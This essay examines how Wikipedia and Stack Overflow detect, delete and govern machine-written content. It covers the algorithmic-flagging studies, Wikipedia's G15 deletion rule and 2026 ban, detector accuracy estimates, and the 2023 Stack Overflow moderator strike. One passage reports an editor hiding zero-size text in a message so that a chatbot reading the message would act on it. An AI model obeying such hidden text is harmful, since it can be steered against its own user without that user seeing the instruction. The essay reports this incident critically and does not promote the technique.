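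Holding back a whole article may discourage people more than holding back an edit. The title of a 2014 paper that Halfaker wrote with Schneider and Gelley, listed in Halfaker (2020), states that pre-publication review reduced newcomers' productivity on the English Wikipedia. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 17-edition study, because a delay is likely to matter much more to someone who has spent a weekend on a draft than to someone who has fixed a date and may never notice the wait.

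### What a flag does to an edit

Wikipedia can also publish edits immediately and use software to direct patrollers' attention. On Recent Changes and watchlists, the RCFilters feature puts a coloured mark beside edits with high ORES scores. A program rather than a reader adds these flags, and a person still decides whether to revert the edit.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, examined this feature on 23 language editions. They compared edits scoring just below the threshold for a flag with edits scoring just above it. The two groups should be about equally bad on average, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is good evidence of the flag's own effect.

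The jumps were large. Just below the threshold for "maybe damaging", editors reverted about 6 percent of edits, and just above it about 17 percent. At the threshold for "likely damaging" the rate went from about 25 to 47 percent. It also depended on who had made the edit:

| Flag | Author | Reverted just below threshold | Reverted just above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
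| Maybe damaging | Any account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Maybe damaging | Account without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Account with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Any account | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, patrollers reverted edits by people without accounts much more often than similarly scored edits by registered editors. Flags narrowed that gap from 18 percentage points to about 6 at the higher threshold. The gap narrowed because patrollers reverted many more edits by registered editors, but they also reverted more edits by people without accounts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues count the narrower gap as a gain in fairness, which it is only in the sense that the two groups were treated more alike.

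The results are less encouraging for registered editors without a user page, or profile, who are usually newcomers. At the lower threshold, the gap in reverts between them and editors with a user page grew from less than 2 points to almost 11, so registered newcomers received far more of the extra reverts than established editors did. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that bias in ORES may partly explain this, but ORES was even more biased against people without accounts, and the gap for them narrowed.

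As a rough test of whether the extra reverts were correct, the study counted how often a third editor undid a revert. For edits by people without accounts, that share was slightly lower when the edit had a flag, falling from 3.08 to 2.81 percent with the "likely damaging" flag. This suggests that flags helped patrollers find bad edits rather than pushing them into mistakes. The evidence is weak because a newcomer's wrongly reverted edit counts only if somebody else notices and restores it. The study found no such improvement for editors without user pages.

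A threshold also draws an arbitrary line, so two almost identical edits get very different scrutiny if their scores fall on either side of it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues prefer Huggle's approach, where patrollers start with the worst-looking edits and work down. This avoids the sudden jump in scrutiny, but edits near the bottom of the list may still get no attention.

### Text that takes longer to judge

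These studies deal mostly with damage that people can recognise quickly. A patroller needs only a few seconds to see that someone has replaced a paragraph with insults. A fluent paragraph with an invented source may look better than the text around it, and the patroller has to look for the source to find the problem. A patroller can check 360 edits an hour at ten seconds each, but only six at ten minutes each. Volunteers who could cover for a broken bot in 2011 might not be able to handle even a small amount of this work.

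The automatic layers may also give patrollers less help. ClueBot NG lowers an edit's score when it contains words that are rare in vandalism, and a language model writing in the style of an encyclopedia will use many of them. Unless other statistics raise the edit's score enough, the bot will leave it alone, and a patroller's tool that relies on similar signals will place it near the bottom of the list. A watchlist is more promising, since it shows changes to people who know the article, regardless of how a program scores them.

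Holding edits for review before publication would ensure that someone looks at them, but a reviewer who checks only for obvious damage will approve a plausible falsehood. *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026), a study of US politicians' pages during the 2024 election, points out that there is little research on how Wikipedia's volunteers cope with pressure at politically sensitive times. New articles take the longest to read, and the English Wikipedia now lets administrators delete some machine-written ones without the usual week of discussion.

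## Wikipedia's deletion rules for machine-written articles

An ordinary deletion on the English Wikipedia requires a seven-day discussion and a consensus among editors, while a language model can write an article in a few minutes. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, editors saw it as a problem that people could generate bogus content faster than anyone could delete it. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* quotes one volunteer who reviews new articles and complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

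Administrators could already delete some pages without discussion, such as vandalism and pure advertising. In August 2025 editors extended this power to machine-written pages that nobody had checked. They have since banned nearly all machine-generated text from articles and adopted a rule that lets editors remove a person's past contributions without checking every claim in them.

A volunteer group called WikiProject AI Cleanup does much of the searching for machine-written text. It began in December 2023, when editors chatting on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed that several strange articles used the same phrases, such as "stands as a testament". This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an IEEE Spectrum interview with the group's co-founder, Ellia Lebleu. The volunteers also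 look at how people edit, since someone who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes probably didn't write them.

### Criterion G15

The rule of August 2025 is criterion G15 of Wikipedia's speedy deletion policy. Any editor can nominate a page, and an administrator decides whether to delete it. As Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the original wording, the page had to show at least one sign that "any reasonable human review" would have removed. Three signs qualified:

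- The page contains text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as a line presenting the finished article or a remark about when the model's training ended.
- It cites books, papers or web pages that don't exist.
- It cites sources that have nothing to do with the subject. The example in the rule, according to heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, is a paper about a beetle species cited in an article on computer science.

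G15 covers drafts as well as articles. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* recommends it when the whole page is obviously machine-generated and not worth keeping, for instance because the subject isn't notable, rather than for every page that shows one of the signs. Under the guide, if the subject deserves an article, volunteers should rewrite the page or cut it down to a stub, a very short article that others can expand.

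The criterion relies on these signs because editors had failed to agree on anything wider. A proposed policy on language models had stalled a couple of years earlier, and heise reports that attempts often failed because nobody could be certain that a model had written a given text. G15 avoids most of that argument because an administrator can see a chatbot's greeting at the top of an article in seconds, and the contributor can hardly dispute that it is there. Someone who leaves the greeting in plainly hasn't read the article, so it makes little sense for a volunteer to spend an hour checking it.

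According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, a high detector score is not a valid reason for deletion under G15, because detectors make a non-trivial number of mistakes, and paraphrasing, spacing or an unfamiliar model can mislead them. The page includes similar cautions about human judgement. In one experiment it cites, expert readers recognised 90 percent of machine-generated texts and wrongly accused 3.3 percent of human ones, while people who seldom used language models did only slightly better than chance. At the experts' rates, if 5 percent of new articles were machine-written, about four in ten of the articles they flagged would be human-written.

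In the summer of 2026, editors renamed criterion G15 from "LLM-generated pages without human review" to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added further technical indicators. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that the discussion left some doubt about how the criterion applies to code. The new name emphasizes where the text came from. This emphasis was probably easier to agree on after editors banned most machine-generated text in March 2026, whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

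### Removing text without checking it

G15 is of little use against someone who has spent months adding fluent paragraphs to dozens of existing articles. Editors cleaning up those additions would ordinarily have to compare each claim with its source, but Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them skip that comparison under certain conditions.

1. Editors work out which of the person's edits are very likely machine-generated and when the person started using a model. Edits from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to qualify.
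2. They check that one of four things is true of the person. An administrator has blocked them for AI use; they have made no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days; they admit to using AI and consent to the clean-up; or editors on a noticeboard have agreed that removal is appropriate. After a block, the person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal may be under way.
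3. They select only edits that match the very likely ones in timing and pattern.
4. They revert those edits to existing articles without reviewing the content. If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, they put a deletion tag on it instead. Their edit summary should link to a discussion that justifies the removal and invite others to reinstate the text.
5. If the tag is still there after five days, an administrator who has not been involved confirms that the conditions hold and deletes the article.

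Any editor can undo a removal, but they then take responsibility for the text and have to check all of it against its sources, rewrite it where necessary and reach agreement with anyone who objects. The same applies to anyone who asks an administrator to restore a deleted article. Editors who repeatedly restore text that breaks the rules are likely to face sanctions.

Whoever wants the text back has to check it. Suppose someone has added material to 40 articles, and each addition takes an hour to check but two minutes to revert. Checking everything would take 40 hours, while reverting it would take 80 minutes plus the time spent on the initial investigation. An editor who cares about three of the articles can then spend three hours checking those additions. Reverting everything also removes sound material, and some of it will stay lost because nobody wants it enough to check it.

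Editors can propose the same article for this kind of deletion more than once, whereas the ordinary procedure allows only one attempt. The difference may matter because other editors sometimes remove the deletion tags. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published by Wiki Education in January 2026, describes such a case. Wiki Education, which runs courses that bring students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, proposed several articles for deletion because a chatbot had made up their content, and other editors removed the tags.

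The guideline's condition about inactive editors allows removal of work by the many people who make a few edits and leave, even if nobody has ever blocked or warned them. These people are also unlikely to notice a tag within five days. The linked discussion and the administrator's check offer some protection, but the administrator checks whether the conditions hold, not whether the article is accurate.

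### The ban on generated text

English Wikipedia's first guideline on writing articles with language models contained only one rule, that editors should not use the models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). It became a guideline on 24 November 2025 and did not cover additions to existing articles. Many editors saw it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

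Administrators were meanwhile blocking people for using language models, and it wasn't clear which rule allowed this. When a reader of The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, asked in October 2025, one editor replied that there was no rule apart from G15, and another suggested the general rules on disruptive editing. Over the following months, reports about language models took up more and more of administrators' time, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed".

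On 20 March 2026 editors replaced the guideline with a much broader one. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, nobody may use a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and adopt some of them after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
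- They may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, subject to separate guidance. Wikipedia lets translators keep the raw output in their own user space or in a draft while they work on it, but they must immediately tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

The guideline also warns that some people simply write like language models, so style alone doesn't justify sanctions.

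Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, and Adair mentions a discussion among more than 40 editors. The vote was nearly unanimous, but few editors took part for a site of this size. A month earlier, editors of the German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 for a ban that also covers discussion pages and allows permanent blocks for repeat offenders, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

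Newer models make up less information than those of 2023. Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, acknowledges progress but still calls the problem "very, very bad".

### How many articles are machine-written

The best-known estimate of machine-generated text on Wikipedia is about 5 percent of new English articles. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on articles created in August 2024 and on articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone used a language model to write them. Binoculars is an open-source program that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1 percent of the older articles, so any flags above that rate in the newer group should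 reflect machine-generated text.

| English articles | Number | Marked by GPTZero | Marked by Binoculars | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created before March 2022 | 2,965 | 39 | 31 | 0 |
| Created in August 2024 | 2,909 | 156 | 96 | 45 |

GPTZero flagged 5.36 percent of the new articles as AI-generated. Subtracting an expected 1 percent of false positives gives the paper's main estimate of 4.36 percent. The measured false-positive rate was 1.3 percent (39 of 2,965), which lowers the estimate to about 4.0 percent. The same method gives only about 2.3 percent for Binoculars, so "about 5 percent" is the less cautious summary.

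The last column is the strongest evidence that the rise was real. If the two detectors had made unrelated mistakes, they would have agreed on about five of the new articles by chance, but they agreed on 45. Brooks and colleagues read those 45 and found eight that promoted a business or other organization and eight that pushed a political view. Others were competent articles on subjects like snake breeds and fungi, by people who seemed to know the subject and to be using a model as a writing aid.

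Bayer (2024), in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, raises two good objections. The two groups of articles may not be comparable, because different software extracted their text and detectors can be sensitive to formatting. The study also didn't report how many of the marked articles editors had already deleted, so it can't show how much machine-generated text readers were seeing. Most of the 45 already carried a warning, such as one about missing sources. However, Brooks and colleagues didn't estimate how many machine-written articles both detectors missed, so they call their figure a lower bound.

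Later evidence covers narrower groups. Wiki Education ran a third detector, Pangram, on 3,078 new articles created by people in its courses since 2022. It flagged 178 of them (5.8 percent), none from before ChatGPT's release. The share rose each term until the spring of 2025. Wiki Education says it brings in about 19 percent of new active editors on the English Wikipedia, but most of these are students completing assignments, so their habits may not be typical.

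In October 2025, the Signpost article *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025) described a more alarming graph, in which the number of edits by accounts blocked for using language models doubles about every 100 days. At that pace it would grow more than twelvefold in a year. But the count depends on how readily administrators block people as well as on how much machine-generated text arrives, and by then administrators had a new deletion rule and more practice at recognising such text. None of these figures shows how many pages administrators have deleted under G15, or how many they missed.

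### What G15 can't catch

Wiki Education's data can also be used to test G15's signs. About half of its staff spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing the 178 marked articles. They expected to find invented sources, but only 7 percent of the articles, about 12, had any. The rest cited real and relevant publications. But more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that a cited source did not contain the claim attached to it. In most of the marked articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

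Under G15, an administrator could have deleted about a dozen of these articles for fake references, and perhaps a few more for leftover chatbot phrases. More than a hundred others had serious problems that G15 doesn't cover and that a reviewer could find only by opening the sources. Wiki Education says most of the edits it reverted looked acceptable on a quick read. When editors adopted G15, Lebleu called it a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases, which seems right.

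Irrelevant sources can take time to identify. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Lebleu's interview, describes a machine-written passage in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage's German and French sources both existed, but the French one was about a different species. A patroller would discover this only by finding the paper and reading enough French to notice.

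Stock phrases made machine-written articles from 2023 easy to spot, but by 2025, according to Le Fil IA, volunteers were relying more on sentence patterns that prove little unless many appear together. Wikipedia's advice page lists the most common signs as of October 2026, including remarks about which sources were available and formatting in Markdown, a markup style that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't. The list is public, so people can use it to avoid suspicion. The page also warns editors against removing only these signs, because any false claims would stay in the article and become harder to find.

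Short additions may be even harder to recognise. *WETBench* (2025), a collection of 101,940 human- and machine-written Wikipedia texts in three languages, includes passages that models wrote for specific editing tasks. These passages resemble human writing more closely than articles a model wrote from a title alone. Results from whole new articles, like those of Brooks and colleagues, may therefore overstate how easy it is to detect a machine-written paragraph in an existing article.

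Software may eventually make sources quicker to check. Bjork-James reports that Bayer had GPT-5 look for errors in each day's featured article for a month. The model suggested 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38. At that rate, about a third of a volunteer's checks would find no error, which is still far better than checking every sentence equally closely. But featured articles are among the site's most carefully reviewed, and the experiment didn't measure how many errors the model missed. A volunteer has also built a tool that compares claims with their sources. Lebleu says it still makes mistakes, so a person has to confirm what it finds.

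### Newcomers who meant well

Someone can break these rules without knowing they exist. A student may ask a chatbot to tidy up notes and assume the result is fine because the references look plausible. Under G15 or presumptive removal, editors can remove the whole contribution, including any accurate parts.

*LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an interview study, found that editors tended to praise or accept model-assisted work by experienced contributors and reject it from newcomers. This is partly because experienced contributors know how to make the text fit Wikipedia's standards, so others are less likely to suspect a model. The difference in treatment may be fair if experienced contributors have also checked the facts, which a polished style doesn't prove. They face false accusations too, and one told the researchers that "being called out wrongly infuriated me".

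A critic in the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* accuses both the English and German editions of handling AI-generated text badly. In one exchange the critic describes, an editor hid text at a font size of zero in a message to an accused author. A person would not see the text, but a chatbot given the message might respond to it. The critic also says that several people have left the German Wikipedia after unfair accusations. One person chose these cases, so they can't show how common such treatment is.

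Editors can point to several safeguards. The cleanup project's guide advises volunteers to talk to a suspected contributor first and, if in doubt, ask how they wrote the text. The ban requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions, and people can recover removed work if they are willing to verify it. That last option may not help newcomers much, since checking an entire article is hard for someone new to citations.

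Wiki Education gives newcomers more help with verification. When Pangram flags text that a participant has added to an article as AI-generated, staff remove it and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the source passage. If the participant can do that, the text may go back, even if AI wrote it. Many students insisted that they had written their text themselves, but staff could decide whether to restore it by checking the sources, without having to prove who wrote it. Instructors who tried to verify such work often couldn't.

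The approach seems to have reduced the problem. Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education had expected about 25 percent of participants to add machine-generated text to live articles in autumn 2025, but Pangram flagged such text from only 5 percent. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update six months later, reports that Pangram flags just above 10 percent of student work, including practice pages. There was no comparison group, and some students may have learned to disguise machine-generated text instead of giving it up. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses.

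Wiki Education would like a similar system to check every edit on Wikipedia. This wouldn't conflict with G15's rule against deleting on a detector's score, since volunteers would use the score only to decide where to look. But Wiki Education's paid staff followed up each alert, and it took half of them a month to get through 178 articles. On the open site, unpaid volunteers would have to do that work.

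## Stack Overflow: a ban on chatbot answers and a moderators' strike

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned chatbot answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, more than two years before Wikipedia adopted G15. Volunteers enforce the rules on both sites, but a company owns Stack Overflow, and in May 2023 it told moderators to stop acting on suspicions that a machine had written an answer. Most of the site's active moderators went on strike. The company believed the moderators were suspending innocent people because of faulty detectors. The moderators replied that they hardly used detectors, but neither side could say how often the moderators were wrong.

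### Points, privileges and test items

Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network, which reward contributors with reputation points. When ChatGPT came out, the author of an answer gained ten points for each upvote and lost two for each downvote. Members gain rights as they earn points. They needed 15 points to upvote, 3,000 to vote to close a question and, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 10,000 for limited moderation tools. Each site also has a few moderators, most of them elected, who can delete posts and suspend accounts on their own authority. Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018) points out that people often confuse the two groups and say "mods" when they mean members with a lot of points.

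Experienced members also work through separate review queues for newcomers' first posts, suspected low-quality posts, suggested edits and questions that somebody wants to close. Some reviewers used to approve everything without reading it, so the software now mixes in test items that look like ordinary tasks but have a known right answer. Reviewers who keep failing them can lose access to the queues for a while. A careful reviewer can pass these tests and still lack the expertise to see that a fluent answer contains code that won't run.

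Reputation points gave people a reason to post chatbot answers. Since one upvote outweighed four downvotes, a contributor could be wrong most of the time and still gain. Deleting an answer cancels its points, but the contributor loses only the minute spent pasting it. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees, and on 2,070 messages about the strike. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues report that many newcomers posted chatbot answers to gain reputation quickly and barely checked them.

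### The ban and the suspensions

Users posted thousands of chatbot answers within days of ChatGPT's release. By 6 December 2022 Stack Overflow had temporarily banned them because too few were correct, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot* (2022). The company supported the ban at first. A frequent answerer who writes as starball later quoted the company's own help page to it. The page said that chatbot answers were so convincing that the signals people normally used to judge an answer no longer worked, and that moderators could suspend users for up to 30 days without warning.

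The ban saved moderators a lot of work, because they could delete an answer without checking whether it was right. In *GPT on the platform*, published in June 2023, the company's vice-president of community, Philippe Beaudette, estimated that users had posted about 700 chatbot answers a week early that year, or around 2.5 percent of all answers. At ten minutes each, checking them for mistakes would have taken nearly 120 hours a week. The company had also tightened a rate limit, making new users wait 30 minutes between their first posts instead of three.

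Moderators suspended far more people after the company allowed suspensions for chatbot use. Beaudette looked at everyone who posted at least three answers in a given week. The share suspended within three weeks of their posts rose from about 0.4 percent in the 16 weeks before the change to 6.6 percent afterwards. Beaudette also calculated that an error rate of one in 50 would have meant about 150 wrongful suspensions in six months. If that rate is a share of all suspensions, there were about 7,500 suspensions in total.

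### The instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023 the company posted an instruction in a private forum for moderators, and it published the full text about two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023). It told moderators to stop using detectors and to ignore or decline any report based on a detector or on intuition. It accepted only an author's voluntary admission as evidence, but it counted obvious leftover chatbot text, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, as an admission. This standard was roughly as strict as the first of Wikipedia's G15 signs. The company also withdrew the 30-day suspension for a first offence.

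Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many bad answers, as long as they gave poor quality as the reason. But then they had to show that the answers were bad, which the ban had spared them from doing. One user commented under the published text that accurate moderation had suddenly become more valuable than accurate content.

A shorter public version appeared the next day. It called for moderators to use a "very strict standard of evidence" but left out that almost nothing would meet it. The moderators knew what the standard was but weren't allowed to share the private text. One moderator said staff had privately stated that the rule covered deletions as well as suspensions.

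### Nine weeks on strike

Moderators began organising in a private chat on 1 June and published an open letter on 5 June. More than 850 people had signed by the time Basheer (2023) reported on it in *Breaking News*, and IT Brew counted well over 1,100 signatures on 9 June. The signatories included 127 of the network's 538 elected or appointed moderators, or 24 percent. The company first gave the share as 11 percent and later as 22 percent.

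The strike was much stronger on Stack Overflow itself. A striking moderator called Zoe told DevClass that 15 of the site's 24 active moderators had joined and that the others had no chance of keeping up with the flags. If all 24 had done equal work, the site lost more than 60 percent of its moderators' capacity. Many ordinary members also stopped flagging, reviewing and voting to close or delete posts.

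The volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, which searches new posts for spam and is run by a volunteer group called Charcoal. When it recognises spam, it can automatically add several flags (up to four, according to *Community automated spam removal project updates*), so only a few people have to agree before the post disappears. One member wrote on the network's site for system administrators that removal usually took less than five minutes. A moderator told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more during the strike.

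There is less evidence about the queues. Wu and colleagues write that queues and spam built up quickly, especially on the large sites. A moderator they interviewed thought smaller sites could manage without moderators for five days, but on Stack Overflow "all the queues would fill up immediately". These accounts come largely from people who supported the strike, and they include no figures for queue length. Still, the company clearly depended on a spam filter it didn't control. It has since built its own using machine learning, and reports that the new filter flagged 80 percent of the spam on Super User, a sister site, in the weeks after its launch on 10 December 2025.

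The strikers' anger predated the instruction. In 2019 the company had removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others resigned in protest. It had also stopped publishing its free archive of the network's questions and answers. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that there would probably have been no strike if the same dispute over AI had come up in 2015. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderators used the site's own features to protest.

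### What the company's data could show

The company had tested detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. The detectors marked 32 percent of them as machine-written. At least one of two detectors marked about half of the posts, and both marked 12 percent.

Stack Exchange concluded that half of the posts marked as machine-written by at least one detector could be human. The test can't show that, because the share also depends on what proportion of all posts are machine-written, and the test contained no machine-written posts.

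Beaudette then reported a larger test of one detector, on 500 older answers of at least 400 characters. The detector gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the number of mistakes depends on how high a score has to be before it counts:

| Score needed for a mark | Human answers wrongly marked |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.97 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.9975 | Fewer than 1 in 50 |

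The company wanted fewer than one mistake in 50. The detector met that standard only at a threshold of 0.9975. The test used 500 answers, so that result is based on fewer than ten mistakes and is very uncertain. Beaudette gave no figure for how many chatbot answers the detector would still catch at such a high threshold.

This was good evidence that the detectors were unusable, and the moderators agreed. It didn't show that the suspensions were wrong, and the company's evidence for that was much weaker.

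Stack Exchange first compared suspensions by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for chatbot use as their share of activity would predict, compared with 2.7 times in Bangladesh, 1.75 in India and 0.6 in the United States. The company blamed detectors that mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for a machine's. That's plausible, since other tests have found this bias, but people in some countries may simply have used ChatGPT more, as one commenter pointed out. The company had a rough way to estimate the number of chatbot answers and could have tried applying it to each country.

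The estimate relied on the drafts that Stack Overflow saves automatically a few seconds after someone stops typing. A person who pastes in a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than one who writes it on the site. Many people leave few drafts for other reasons, so the method can't identify individual chatbot answers, but a change in the overall pattern suggests a change in how often people paste answers. Using this method, Beaudette estimated that chatbot answers had fallen to between 70 and 100 a week by June 2023.

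The suspension rate had not fallen with them. At that rate, about 110 of the people who posted three or more answers in a given week would soon be suspended. Beaudette reasoned that if all of them were posting chatbot answers, the site should have been receiving at least 330 such answers a week. The company concluded that many of the suspensions were probably mistakes.

But 330 isn't a minimum. Moderators could suspend someone for a single chatbot answer, so a person who pasted one answer and wrote two would count as well. If everyone suspended had done that, 110 chatbot answers a week would account for all the suspensions, which is close to the company's estimate. Starball also pointed out that people who wanted to avoid suspension had a good reason to edit an answer after pasting it. That would leave more drafts and lower the estimate even if the number of chatbot answers stayed the same.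 The gap is still some evidence of mistakes, because people who paste answers often paste a lot of them, but it doesn't show how many mistakes there were.

The company also linked the suspensions to a 42 percent fall in the number of people posting three or more answers a week. Beaudette argued that removing about 7 percent of these people would be damaging even if every suspension were correct. In any given week, only 32 percent of the group had posted as much during the previous eight weeks, so most were not established regulars. The group also included newcomers who pasted in three answers within days of joining. Correct suspensions reduce the number of frequent answerers just as much as mistaken ones.

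Finally, the company could not confirm the grounds for many of the suspensions that people appealed. It found this alarming, because it could almost always verify moderators' other decisions. A partial explanation emerged during the settlement talks. Staff had internal guidance almost never to ask a moderator about a decision, but moderators had been sending people to the company on the assumption that staff would ask them.

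### What the moderators relied on

Zoe told DevClass that most of the moderators' methods didn't use detectors because detectors were unreliable. The moderators looked at patterns in a user's behavior, combined with other signs that they didn't want to make public. Another Stack Overflow moderator wrote that the detectors' failings had been obvious since about the second week.

Ordinary members who hunted for chatbot answers worked in a similar way. In the comments listed in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), one member says they start with a post that seems suspicious and then rely heavily on the user's history. Another thought that some people could recognise unedited ChatGPT output at a very high rate from the text alone, and that a longer history improved their chances further. For example, if someone who writes three short, clumsy answers a year posts 15 polished ones on five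 programming languages in an afternoon, their history gives a moderator reason to be suspicious even without a detector.

In its instruction, Stack Exchange reasonably argued that users had trained their instincts partly on detector results. If a detector keeps flagging non-native speakers' phrasing, people who check their guesses against it will learn to distrust that phrasing too. A moderator who never uses a detector could pick up the habit from colleagues who do.

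Nobody knew the moderators' own error rate. One striking moderator complained that the company couldn't point to a single confirmed case of a wrongful suspension. Beaudette answered that this was impossible in principle, because if the company could tell which suspensions were wrong, it would have a method for identifying chatbot answers and would give it to the moderators. That is true of individual cases, but the company could still have estimated the rate by giving moderators a mix of chatbot answers and posts from before ChatGPT, which it had already used to test the detectors.

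### The settlement and the rule since

Three negotiators for the strikers and three for the company announced an agreement on 2 August 2023, and the call to strike ended on 7 August. DevClass reported that moderation seemed back to normal, although users were still debating whether the strike was over.

The agreement replaced the admission rule with a list of signs. Moderators may remove an answer that shows one strong sign, which almost never occurs in human writing, or several weaker ones. They normally warn the user first and suspend them if they continue. Moderators and experienced users propose new signs and test them with the company's data and research teams. At the time of the agreement, a member of the company's staff had to approve each one. The company also began developing a test, unavailable during the dispute, of how well moderators recognise machine-generated text.

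Unlike Wikipedia's list, this one is private so that people can't use it to disguise chatbot text. But someone whose answer is removed can't see what counted against it, so much depends on whether staff examine appeals properly. The company changed its guidance so that staff could ask moderators to explain their decisions.

Two other terms dealt with how the conflict had started. Moderators now get at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide rule, and staff can't order them to act against users without a public policy that supports it. The company also promised to warn people who paste text into the answer box, because the moderators' data suggested that many of the users they had suspended didn't know about the ban. A warning like this takes no reviewer time and stops some well-meaning contributors before their answers reach a queue.

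Some members did not come back and moved to Codidact, a non-profit site with a similar design, but it remained small. Someone who had helped set up an alternative site told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

The ban was still in force in November 2025. Stack Overflow gives several reasons for it on its help pages, including that chatbots may make things up and can't cite their sources properly. Another is that anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can easily get one elsewhere, a reason that would hold even if the answers were always correct.

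Other sites in the network set their own rules. Physics Stack Exchange also bans machine-generated content, and one of its moderators asks members to use the standard flags, which send a post to the review queues, before writing a custom report that only moderators can see. The moderator recommends, among others, the flag for rude or abusive posts, arguing that chatbot answers waste everyone's time. If reviewers uphold that flag, the author loses a substantial number of points. Authors with points to lose can therefore end up with fewer than they had before posting, whereas deletion alone only removes the points the answer earned.

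### What the ban did to the answers

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study in the journal Information Systems Research, compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that had no such ban. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on one site from the change on the other over the same period. Anything that affected both sites equally should cancel out.

After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex in their language and more positive in tone than those on the Reddit forum. They also received more upvotes. The ban had no discernible effect on how people wrote questions. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggests fewer people contributed for the first time.

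The fall in activity is hard to attribute to the ban. ChatGPT came out less than a week earlier, so comparing Stack Overflow before and after the ban is almost the same as comparing it before and after ChatGPT. Using the Reddit forum as a comparison corrects for this only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites at the same rate, which seems unlikely. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Burtch and colleagues that daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by 12 percent after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit's more sociable forums held up better. Newcomers may have stayed away because a chatbot had already answered their simple questions.

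The change in the answers is easier to believe. The researchers ran a separate experiment in which 440 people responded to a scenario. Contributors made more effort to show that they knew the subject when the rules restricted AI, which could explain the longer and more complex answers. The researchers also found support in Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, although that removed the tool itself and so doesn't directly test a website's rule against using it. The upvotes are more ambiguous. Readers may have liked the answers better, but moderators were also deleting many poor ones, so each remaining answer had less competition for votes.

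Starball made a simpler comparison in June 2023, using the network's public data. Deleted answers per new question jumped in December 2022, but surviving answers per question stayed near 0.74 before and after ChatGPT's release, after drifting down from about 0.8 in 2020. Starball concluded that the network had kept its regular contributors and gained a crowd of "reputation prospectors", whose answers moderators and flaggers had mostly removed.

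The jump in deletions fits that account well. The steady ratio is weaker support, because it counts all undeleted answers, including chatbot answers that nobody recognised. The ratio would look the same if some regulars had left and undetected chatbot answers had replaced theirs.

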